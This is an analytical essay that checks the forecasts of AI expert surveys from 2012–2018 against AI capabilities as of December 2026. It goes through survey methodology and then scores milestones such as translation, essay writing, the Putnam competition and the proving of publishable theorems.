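# How early expert surveys on AI compare with what happened

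## The surveys and what they asked

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people who work in the field when machines will be able to do particular things, when they will match humans at everything, and whether the result will be good or bad. Such surveys go back at least to the early 1970s, when the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. He asked how long computers would need to reach adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was "more than fifty years", according to results reprinted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Interest revived after 2006, and four surveys between 2012 and 2018 each drew well over a hundred responses.

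Of the four surveys, the one with the largest expert sample ran in May and June 2016. Its 352 respondents gave forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and the ten-year horizon for those forecasts ended in mid-2026. They also predicted that machines would take decades to outperform humans at everything, and gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Nobody can check those two answers yet. Accurate forecasts on the narrow tasks would support them only if the accuracy came from skill, and if that skill extended to forecasts decades ahead and to predicting how machines' abilities will affect people.

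### The people who answered

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, the project of building one system with human-like breadth), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question to AI and robotics researchers early in 2017, and to readers of a news site for comparison. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives the results of a survey that a team from Auburn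 University conducted at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018.

| Survey | Who received it | Answers | Response rate | Human-level AI means | Dates for a 10% / 50% / 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, 549 people | 170 | 31% | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 / 2061 / no headline figure |
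| Walsh, 2017 | AI conference authors; robotics authors and fellows | 200 AI, 101 robotics | Not reported | Same as Müller and Bostrom | AI: 2035 / 2061 / 2109. Robotics: 2033 / 2065 / 2118 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 406 attendees of ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI | 164 complete | 40.4% | AI systems together can do 90%, or 99%, of the tasks people are paid for, at a typical human's level | 90% of tasks: 2028 / 2043 / 2068. 99%: 2043 / 2068 / 2117 |

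(Grace and colleagues and Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected numbers of years, which the table adds to the year of the survey.)

The response rates are not directly comparable. The 40.4% in the last row is a share of people who had already agreed in person to take part and given an email address, so it excludes anyone who declined at the conference. Walsh's robotics figure has no denominator because invitations went out until at least a hundred people had replied. Müller and Bostrom's 31% combines groups with different rates, including 10% for the Greek association and 65% for the AGI conferences, whose participants supplied 72 of the 170 answers.

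Walsh suspected that those AGI enthusiasts had pulled the 2040 date forward, and they had, somewhat. Their own median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. But the 29 highly cited authors who replied gave a median of 2050, still more than a decade earlier than Walsh's experts gave for the same definition, so enthusiasm for AGI explains only part of the difference. Skeptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, declined to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 non-respondents, but only three answered, too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

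Grace and colleagues did more to address this problem. Their invitation did not mention the subject, the survey took about twelve minutes, and they paid $250 to every tenth person who finished. The 21% response rate is not unusual for this kind of work. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the method by the research group that ran the survey, cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%. The team also looked up 399 researchers who had not replied and found that respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,740 on average against 4,530). The paper describes these differences as small, though its own tests show they are very unlikely to be due to chance. They probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a person expected human-level AI. The region where someone had earned their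 undergraduate degree did predict it. Respondents with degrees from Asia gave a date 30 years away and those with degrees from North America gave one 74 years away, but respondents were similar by region to the people who had not replied.

### What counted as human-level

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid terms already associated with a particular camp. They defined it as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most entries on a list of professions or the professions that most people work in. Grace and colleagues kept the term but defined it more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself the qualification,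 such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They asked a smaller group about *full automation of labor*, the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This group gave much later dates, although the two events sound nearly the same.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about human tasks instead of HLMI, meaning anything people are currently paid to do. They distinguished tasks from jobs, since an AI system might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. They also distinguished a collection of narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, from a single broadly capable system. The median forecast for an even chance of AI performing 90% of tasks was 25 years for the narrow systems and 32.5 years for the broad one. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

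Across surveys, harder targets hardly produced later forecasts, although they should have. Walsh's experts said 2061 and 2065, while the machine-learning researchers, who were given a harder definition, had a plain median of 2057 among those who answered in the format Walsh used. Grace and colleagues call the two questions almost identical and take the agreement as a sign that their result holds beyond machine learning, but they also say their definition is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which Walsh used. Either the groups differed in ways that cancelled out, or many respondents skimmed the definition and answered something closer to "when will AI be as good as us?" The 2018 survey gives some support to the second explanation, because when the same people were asked about 90% and 99% of tasks in separate, consecutive questions, their median was 25 years later for 99%.

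Walsh was mainly interested in jobs. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 study had put 47% of American employment at risk from automation. They trained their statistical model on 70 occupations that they and some colleagues labelled by hand, 37 of them as at risk within two decades. Walsh gave the same 70 to three much larger groups. The median AI expert marked 33 as at risk, the median roboticist 29, and the median reader of the news site 37, the same number as in the original study. The readers also expected HLMI sooner, with an even chance by 2039. They had come to the survey through an article about a program beating top poker players, which may have made them less cautious. People who expected HLMI later tended to mark fewer occupations, so the two sets of answers are at least consistent. The 90% dates of 2109 and 2118 are less reliable than the others because the last dated option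 on the form was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". Any median beyond 2100 therefore depends on an assumption about how far off "after 2100" is.

### Forecasts as curves

None of these people simply named a year. A forecast of this kind is a *cumulative distribution*: a curve that gives, for each future date, the probability that the event has happened by then. If $T$ is the number of years until the event, the curve is

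$$F(t) = P(T \le t).$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that machines could take over truck driving within 5 years, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 20. Then $F(5) = 0.1$, $F(10) = 0.5$ and $F(20) = 0.9$. The chance that it happens between years 5 and 10 is $F(10) - F(5) = 0.4$, or 40%. The remaining 10% is the chance that it happens after year 20 or never. The curve cannot fall, since an event that has happened by year 10 has also happened by year 20.

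Newspapers usually report the year in which the experts' averaged forecast reaches 50%. When Grace and colleagues write that AI will produce high-school essays "by 2026", they mean that the averaged forecast reached an even chance in about that year. They also found that 20 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. This was not a prediction that all 20 would be achieved, because a forecaster who gives events a 50% chance expects about half of them not to happen.

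There are two ways to get points on such a curve out of a person. The *fixed-probabilities question* supplies the chances and asks for the dates: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance? The *fixed-years question* supplies the dates and asks for the chances: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? Müller and Bostrom and Walsh used only the first. Grace and colleagues used both, each for half of their respondents. (For HLMI the last date on the fixed-years form was 40 years instead of 50, because of a typing error.)

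AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the full results page, gives the truck-driving numbers above as the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. The other half of the sample gave medians of 50% within 10 years, 75% within 20 and 95% within 50. The two sets of answers match at ten years but differ at twenty, where the fixed-probabilities answers give 90% and the others 75%. A perfectly consistent group would have produced the same curve either way, and the two halves disagreed by more than this on several other questions.

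The fixed-years format is easier to check against events because it includes a probability for the ten-year mark, which the fixed-probabilities format often lacks. For example, the median answers for the school essay were 2, 7 and 15 years, which puts the ten-year probability between 50% and 90%, but a more exact figure requires fitting a curve through the points.

### How the 2016 survey divided its questions

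Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, picked at random, because giving three numbers for every task would have been tiring. Because the tasks were assigned at random, people who answered about StarCraft should not differ systematically from those who answered about laundry. Each respondent answered in one format throughout. The tasks were the fifth of seven blocks, after the respondent had given dates for HLMI or for a set of occupations.

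Few people answered each question. Twenty-four gave forecasts for StarCraft II, 30 for laundry and 52 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world. These groups were split between the two formats, so a median can rest on about a dozen people. The answers also tend to be round numbers. In the fixed-probabilities format, 15 of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly ten years for an even chance, including tasks as different as assembling any LEGO set, writing a hit song and transcribing speech in a noisy room. Many people who answered "ten years" probably meant a fairly long time, but not a very long one.

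The milestones' short labels also leave out conditions that account for much of the difficulty, and an impressive demonstration that misses one of these conditions does not meet the milestone. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the wording that respondents saw. "Go" meant beating the best players after training on no more games than they had played themselves. According to the printout, AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol that spring, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000. For the laundry milestone, a system had to fold clothes as well *and as fast* as the median clothing-store employee.

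### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, which meant that one of the world's best-funded labs could build a system to do it in under a year. They were asked to ignore whether any lab would want to.

Forecasts of when a task will be feasible are harder to check than forecasts of events. A task was feasible in mid-2026 if a leading lab, starting then, could have finished it before mid-2027. If a lab demonstrated the task before mid-2026, it was feasible by then. A demonstration in the spring of 2027 would be good evidence that the task was feasible in mid-2026, though not proof, since the lab may have used a method invented after that date. If no lab ever demonstrates the task, it may still have been feasible, because few well-funded labs have a reason to spend a year on a task like playing Angry Birds.

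Levermore (2023) read the definition in much this way in an early scoring of the milestones. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore checked the forecasts that looked five and a half years ahead and counted only what labs had publicly achieved. That rule is clear and easy to apply, but, as Levermore says, it probably undercounts, because some milestones may have been feasible without a lab publicly achieving them.

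Three verdicts fit the definition better than a plain yes or no. A milestone is *demonstrated* if someone has publicly done it exactly as the survey worded it. It is *probably feasible* if nobody has done exactly that but a leading lab could likely do so within a year. It is *not shown* if there is no good evidence of either. A strict count of successes includes only the demonstrated milestones, and a generous count adds the probably feasible ones. Grace and colleagues collected their last answers on 28 June 2016, so the extra year runs to the end of June 2027. Every "not shown" verdict is provisional until then.

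### Which answers are ready to score

In the fixed-years format, the median probabilities of reaching the 32 milestones within ten years ranged from 1% for a bestselling novel and 5% for publishable theorems to 90% for Angry Birds. The forecasts to test therefore include confident ones at both ends and many near the middle.

A second group of forecasts includes dates that have passed, but these forecasts are hard to judge. The 2016 survey gave the chance that, within ten years, machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people in each of four occupations: 50% for truck driver, 30% for retail salesperson, 5% for surgeon and 0% for AI researcher. Even if a fleet of driverless trucks were running, people could still argue about whether it cost less than human drivers. Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought that AI could do 40% of paid human tasks by 2023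 and 60% by 2028. This is hard to check because nobody keeps a list of every task that people are paid for. The respondents also disagreed about the starting point, with a median of 21.5% for 2018 and answers across almost the entire range. The same survey had four short-range questions meant to test forecasting ability, on subjects such as whether self-driving cars would arrive by the end of 2019 and 2021. All of those dates have passed, but the paper does not give the probabilities that people assigned. It reports only that 41 of 157 experts answered at least one of the questions with 0% or 100%.

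Some of the early dates for human-level AI have also passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022, and the averaged curve of the 2016 survey reached 10% in 2025. By those dates, no machine could do every task better and more cheaply than a person, or was clearly as good as a typical worker in most professions. This barely counts against the forecasters, since an event given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. In Oren Etzioni's poll of March 2016, which Walsh describes, none of the 80 fellows of the main American AI association who replied expected superintelligence within ten years. They were right, but the options on the form were so coarse ("10–25 years", "more than 25 years") that little else can be checked.

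The remaining answers cannot be checked yet. The even-chance dates for HLMI fall between 2040 and 2068, and Walsh's two-decade period for the 70 occupations ends in 2037. Answers about how fast technology would advance after HLMI, or how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, can be checked only once it exists. Answers about how the past might have gone differently can never be checked, such as respondents' estimate that half as much research effort over the previous decade would have meant 30% less progress.

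### Why ask AI researchers at all

Grace and colleagues raised this objection themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had followed political experts' predictions over many years and found them less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. AI seems even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs, and anyone who could foresee a breakthrough in detail would already have nearly made it.

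But they also argue that technology often improves steadily over long periods, even though single inventions are unpredictable. Computer hardware, genome sequencing and solar power have improved this way, and so has AI performance in game-playing, computer vision and some kinds of logical problem-solving. Researchers who know the trend in their own field can extend it without foreseeing any particular discovery. A group's combined forecast also usually beats that of a member picked at random. The argument is reasonable, but it works best for tasks that already had a measured trend in 2016. It works much less well for writing a bestselling novel or for "every task", which had no measured trend to extend.

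Others who ran these surveys made more modest claims. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions, and noted that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away whenever they are made. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a report on later rounds of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

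The 2016 paper noted that forecasts for many of the milestones would come due within a decade and would then provide evidence about "the reliability of individual experts". But each expert forecast only four tasks, which is too few to reliably distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. The forecasts of the group as a whole can be compared with 32 outcomes.

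## What happened by December 2026: language, code, mathematics and perception

Nineteen of the 32 milestones involve language, code, mathematics or perception. By December 2026, ten had been demonstrated and the other nine were probably feasible, though some only barely.

The table below shortens the full wordings that AI Impacts published. The even-chance dates are medians from the fixed-probabilities question and the ten-year chances are medians from the fixed-years question, so the two columns can be inconsistent, as they are for the school essay.

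In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander judged that AI had already reached ten of these 19. Eight of those verdicts still look right. The other two, on sorting and on explaining moves, depend on a loose reading of the wording. AI has since reached two more, translation and the Putnam competition.

Hardly anyone has run the exact comparisons that the survey described, such as a chatbot against a topic expert with a search engine. A task still counts as "demonstrated" if public use leaves little doubt about how the comparison would come out. It is "probably feasible" if a fair test could still go either way, and "partial" if the evidence meets only some of the conditions.

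| Milestone, with the survey's conditions | Even chance by | Chance within ten years | Verdict | First convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent bilingual with no translating skill, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 2023 | 50% | Demonstrated | Large language models, 2023–24 |
| Translate a newly found, difficult language into English as well as a team of experts, using one document that exists in both languages | 2036 | 20% | Probably feasible | Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang, 2024 (partial) |
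| Translate speech in a new language, learning it only from unlimited films with subtitles in that language | 2026 | 30% | Probably feasible | Translation learned from single-language text, 2022 (partial) |
| Handle phone banking as well as human operators, including one-off requests, without annoying customers more | 2022 | 40% | Probably feasible | Large-scale AI customer service, 2024 (partial) |
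| Answer any easily searchable factoid question better than a topic expert with internet access, using answers found online | 2021 | 50% | Demonstrated | Chatbots with web search, 2023 |
| Do the same for factual but open-ended questions | 2026 | 50% | Demonstrated | Chatbots with web search, 2023 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer | 2026 | 40% | Demonstrated | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
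| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 25% | Demonstrated | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Write concise, efficient, readable Python for algorithms like quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and examples of quicksort at work | 2026 | 50% | Demonstrated | Codex, 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training, without being given the form of the solution | 2021 | 50% | Probably feasible | Disputed |
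| Spend time in a virtual world, then write down the differential equations that govern it | 2026 | 20% | Probably feasible | Equations recovered from recorded motion, 2009 (partial) |
| Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | Demonstrated | The contest of December 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and generate the theorems too | 2066 | 5% | Probably feasible | OpenAI's mass release, October 2026 (partial) |
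| Group images of unseen objects into classes, after training on entirely different classes | Around the end of 2020 | 50% | Demonstrated | Clustering of unseen ImageNet classes, 2020 |
| See one labeled image of a new object, then recognize it in real scenes as a typical person can | 2024 | 25% | Probably feasible | Models that accept example images, 2023–25 (partial) |
| Build a 3D model from a short video, good enough for a realistic video from a very different angle | 2026 | 50% | Demonstrated | Neural radiance fields, 2020–21 |
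| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2026 | 65% | Demonstrated | Whisper, September 2022 |
| Read a passage aloud so that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's | 2026 | 50% | Probably feasible | Neural speech synthesis, from 2017 (partial) |
| Explain a machine's moves, in any game it plays well, in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman | 2026 | 30% | Probably feasible | ChatGPT, November 2022 (partial) |

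### Translation, with and without teaching material

The ordinary translation milestone sets a low standard of skill but covers a wide range of texts. Specialized systems met a higher standard on news. In 2018 Microsoft reported Chinese-to-English news translations that judges rated equal to professional work. In 2020 a system from Charles University in Prague preserved the meaning of English news in Czech better than a professional agency did. Alexander still didn't count the milestone as met in 2023, which was reasonable, since news is only one kind of text.

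Large language models then extended the range of text that machines could translate well. The 2024 round of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation, included fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech. In several language pairs, human judges rated the best systems level with professional translators, who are harder to match than unskilled bilinguals.

Translating a newly found language is much harder, because nobody can collect training data for it. The closest test so far used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but did clearly worse than that person into English, the direction the survey specified.

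That test was also easier than the survey's task because it supplied a grammar book written by a linguist, which a newly found language would not have. This may not matter much, because in later experiments on Kalamang most of the benefit came from the translated sentences, not the explanations of grammar. The survey also specified that every word in the text would appear somewhere in the parallel document, which makes the task a large but finite puzzle, and models have improved a great deal at long puzzles since 2024. Still, the test compared models with one language learner, while the survey asked about a team of experts, and this is the least secure "probably feasible" in the table.

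The film milestone sounds similar but is easier. Its subtitles are in the new language, so the films never supply a translation. They do supply speech matched with text, which a speech recognizer needs for training, and an unlimited amount of text in the language. Google showed in May 2022 that text alone can be enough for the translation step when it added 24 languages to Google Translate using a model that had seen translated examples for other languages but none for these. A lab could combine speech recognition and translation using existing methods. No lab has an obvious reason to restrict itself to films, which may be why the exact task has remained hypothetical.

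### Banking calls, questions and essays

Companies have tried to replace customer-service staff with AI, with mixed results. In February 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. In 2025 the firm began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot for phone calls, then reversed the decision in August 2025 after finding that it still needed the staff.

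Neither case settles whether the milestone is feasible. Klarna's assistant worked by text, and an ordinary company's deployment in 2025 is weaker than what a leading lab could build by mid-2027 if it made banking calls its main project. Much of the remaining difficulty is in handling unusual requests, for which the system needs access to the bank's records and permission to change them, rather than in speaking pleasantly. "Probably feasible" seems right, but the two reversals are a reason not to give a more confident rating.

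The three question-answering milestones are less doubtful. Alexander dated all of them to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. That is slightly early for two of them, because they require a system that finds its answers on the internet, and the first ChatGPT could not search. OpenAI had built WebGPT, a research model that could, in December 2021. Evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to open-ended questions 56% of the time over answers from people using the same browser. But those people were not experts on the topics, and the public got chatbots with web search only in 2023.

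"Better than an expert" is an odd standard for easy questions, since an expert with a search engine should get nearly all of them right. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for its models, and so harder than "how many species of lizard live in Great Britain?", one of the survey's examples. A person who checked a sample of them matched the reference answer about 94% of the time, and by early 2025 a search tool from the company Perplexity scored about the same. On easier questions covering every topic, a single expert would probably do no better than such a tool. The milestone about questions without settled answers requires only "good answers", with no comparison to humans, and ChatGPT gave those from the start.

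People argued more about the essay milestone in 2023 than they should have. In early tests, teachers gave some of ChatGPT's history essays poor grades, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays and is harder than most high-school coursework. The condition about plagiarism detectors also seems to mean something different now than it did in 2016, when a detector compared an essay with existing documents. Newly generated text passes that test easily. Software that tries to recognize AI writing came later, mostly as a response to ChatGPT, so an essay that it flags still meets the survey's condition.

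### Code, sorting and the laws of a virtual world

Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, could write quicksort in 2021. Whether this met the survey's condition is disputed, because the system was to be "given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists going through quicksort. Codex had trained on public code that contained many implementations of quicksort, so on a strict reading it had been given far more.

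The strict reading is possible but fits poorly with the rest of the questionnaire, where limits on training are explicit, as in the Go milestone. The Python milestone describes what the system is given as a task. On that reading, Codex and its successors qualify, and current models write far more complicated programs from far vaguer instructions.

The sorting milestone looks like the same task, and its natural reading is the strict one. Respondents saw it next to a description of Neural GPUs, networks that learned to add short numbers and could then add much longer ones. The survey also noted that one kind of network had already learned to sort from step-by-step traces, but did not count this as enough because such traces reveal much of the method. The milestone is therefore about learning to sort from examples. A chatbot can write a program that sorts lists of any length, but only after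 reading many descriptions of how to sort.

Alexander accepted 2022 as the date. Researchers have trained networks to sort longer lists than they saw in training, but usually with traces or an architecture designed for sorting. A leading lab could probably do this without either, given a year. Researchers lost interest in the problem once models could write the sorting program, so the lack of a clean demonstration is little evidence that the problem is hard.

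Programs have been able to derive physical laws from data since at least 2009, when Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University fed recordings of swinging pendulums into a program that recovered the equations of motion. The survey's task also required the agent to choose its own experiments. In the survey's example, an agent plays with a ball in a game engine and then writes down Newton's laws. This would not be a fair test of a modern language model, because the model's training data already includes Newton's laws.

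NewtonBench, released in 2025, is a better test because it alters known physical laws and lets language models run experiments in simulated systems to find out what has changed. The best models recovered many of the simpler laws but did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the measurements noisier. The survey's virtual world has exact laws and no noise, which makes them easier to recover. No single system seems to do the whole task, from moving around in a visual world to writing down its equations.

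### The Putnam competition

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is an annual exam for undergraduates in North America. Entrants get six hours for twelve problems, each worth ten points, and must write full proofs. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, reports in *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) that 4,335 students took part on 6 December 2025. The median score was 2 out of 120 and the top score was 110.

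The most direct evidence comes from the competition's own graders. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that the organizers accepted six complete sets of AI solutions and the official jury marked them. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running inside a program that made it check and revise its proofs, scored 86%, or about 103 points. This was seven points fewer than the winner and would have placed it among the top three entrants. The jury knew that the solutions came from AI, which could have made its marking stricter or more lenient.

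Other teams had their systems write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, instead of relying on a jury. AxiomProver, the startup Axiom's system, got the 2025 Putnam problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it solved eight problems within the exam time and eventually all twelve. It solved the last four over the "following days", according to the company's record of the solutions, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. One problem about counting permutations, whose proof a person could sketch in a couple of paragraphs, took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean.

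Eight complete solutions are worth about 80 points, so AxiomProver would not have matched the best students within six hours. ByteDance's system came closer to that time limit but used a lot of hardware. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that it solved eleven problems within nine hours, using up to 40 days of computing on a single Nvidia H20 chip, or the equivalent, for each problem. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) and *LEAP* (2026) report that two further systems solved all twelve.

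The *LEAP* paper also shows how much the program around the model matters. When asked to write complete Lean proofs directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the twelve problems in 128 attempts at each. LEAP, which builds proofs in steps and uses the errors that Lean reports, solved all twelve in two runs. Relying on such a program does not count against the milestone, since the survey did not limit how a lab could assemble its system.

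The survey did not mention time for the Putnam milestone, although it did for laundry. Someone who insists on the six-hour limit that students face can still object to the Lean results. But the DeepSeek entry met the milestone's wording without Lean. It wrote in ordinary mathematical prose and, according to the people who mark the exam, did as well as the best human entrants.

Contest results since then strengthen the verdict. By January 2026 a system called Aleph Prover had solved 668 of 672 problems from past Putnam exams, at an average cost of $68 each, according to a leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Past problems have published solutions that a model may have seen, so new contests are better evidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the best available model had scored under 5% a year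 earlier. In July a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). The Putnam takes place on the first Saturday of December, so the 2025 exam is the latest with published results.

### Publishable theorems

Alexander's table shortens the theorem milestone to proving new theorems as difficult as those in top journals, which AI has certainly done. Whether AI has met the full milestone depends on the conditions the table leaves out: the machine must do this routinely and autonomously, and must generate the theorems itself.

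Difficulty is the easy part to judge, because the survey set the standard as what top journals would publish "today", meaning in 2016. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks, including one by an independently written checking program, that all finished without errors by the next day. A month earlier OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

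A journal would also want a paper that people can follow, which can come later than the proof. Rubinstein's own guide to the Riemann proof is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean version for its central inequality. Less spectacular work has already passed peer review. In May 2026 journals accepted proofs from Axiom's system, each with a readable version and a Lean version, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

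The most famous of these proofs needed more human guidance than some of the others. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, had prepared for it for years, and steered Claude toward combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. By Alpöge's account, Claude was far ahead by the end, but it was not working autonomously, because it needed an expert to find the right starting point. Nor was the work autonomous on a proof that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December, of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. A team of AI agents did that work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

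OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence of autonomy, although its individual results are less well known. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and came from giving a model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In those cases, nobody coached the model through the argument. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot see how much of a hint the other prompts contained.

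This release is also the best evidence that AI can do such work routinely. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. They estimate the computing cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at this level of mathematics.

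The complete solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems. Human specialists had failed to solve these problems, and no mathematician solves 6% of the open problems they look at, so this rate is compatible with "routinely". The word more naturally means that a system keeps producing such theorems without special effort, and more than 200 in one release satisfies that. This would have been harder to argue earlier in the year. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in June got six or seven out of ten on First Proof, a set of research-level test problems. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems that summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many attempts had failed.

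The remaining task is generating the theorems, and there is little evidence from 2026 of AI doing this. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, people also stated the local smoothing and Cohen–Lenstra conjectures, and OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems. In January, Axiom described the usual arrangement as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs". *Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing among the abilities that MathArena does not measure, so there is no good score for it either.

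Models produce statements of their own while they work, such as the lemmas, or smaller theorems, needed for a long proof. A model that fails to settle a conjecture but proves a special case may also have chosen which case to prove. But top journals publish theorems that other mathematicians will care about, and a lemma or special case usually isn't one.

Most of the models MathArena tested were also poor at recognizing false statements. Its researchers took theorems from recent papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. In the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 avoided offering a proof of the false statement 72% of the time, but every other model in the comparison did so less than 40% of the time, and several less than 15%. A model with this weakness would produce many false theorems if it proposed its own. Lean removes most of this problem because it won't accept a proof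 of a false statement, and 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof.

A lab that wanted to meet the full wording could have a model propose thousands of statements, try to prove them all, discard the failures and rank the rest. Every step except the ranking has worked at scale. Ranking theorems by interest is a matter of taste, but journals contain many natural generalizations of known results, and models have been trained on most of those journals. "Probably feasible" therefore describes the milestone better than "demonstrated". The October release came a few months after the survey's ten-year mark, but well within the extra year that the definition of feasible allows.

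### Images and speech

The milestone about grouping unseen images was close to what researchers were already testing in 2016. Kai Han and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2020 that a network trained on 882 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, could sort pictures from 30 other classes into the right groups about 82% of the time. They told the network how many groups to make, which made the task easier. The survey asked for "correct" grouping without setting a threshold, so it is debatable whether 82% meets the milestone. But methods have improved since, and Alexander's date of 2021 is fair.

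Whether AI has achieved one-shot recognition is harder to settle, even though the task has a clear human standard. After seeing one labeled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, the system must recognize it in nature photographs as well as a typical person would. Current models that take images as input can do this for many objects. But a model trained on billions of web images has already seen platypuses, so success with them doesn't show that it can learn to recognize a new object from one picture. Finding objects that are absent from the training data takes effort.

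People can also recognise objects that are partly hidden, poorly lit or seen from odd angles, where models can still fail in ways that people do not. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested models on a contest for middle-school children. GPT-5.5 answered 95% of the questions that needed visual reasoning, but models in general kept making mistakes on problems that have to be solved by looking rather than by first describing the picture in words. This is only indirect evidence about recognition, because those questions tested reasoning. Given a year, a lab could probably match a typical person at one-shot recognition, but it would need a carefully designed test to prove it.

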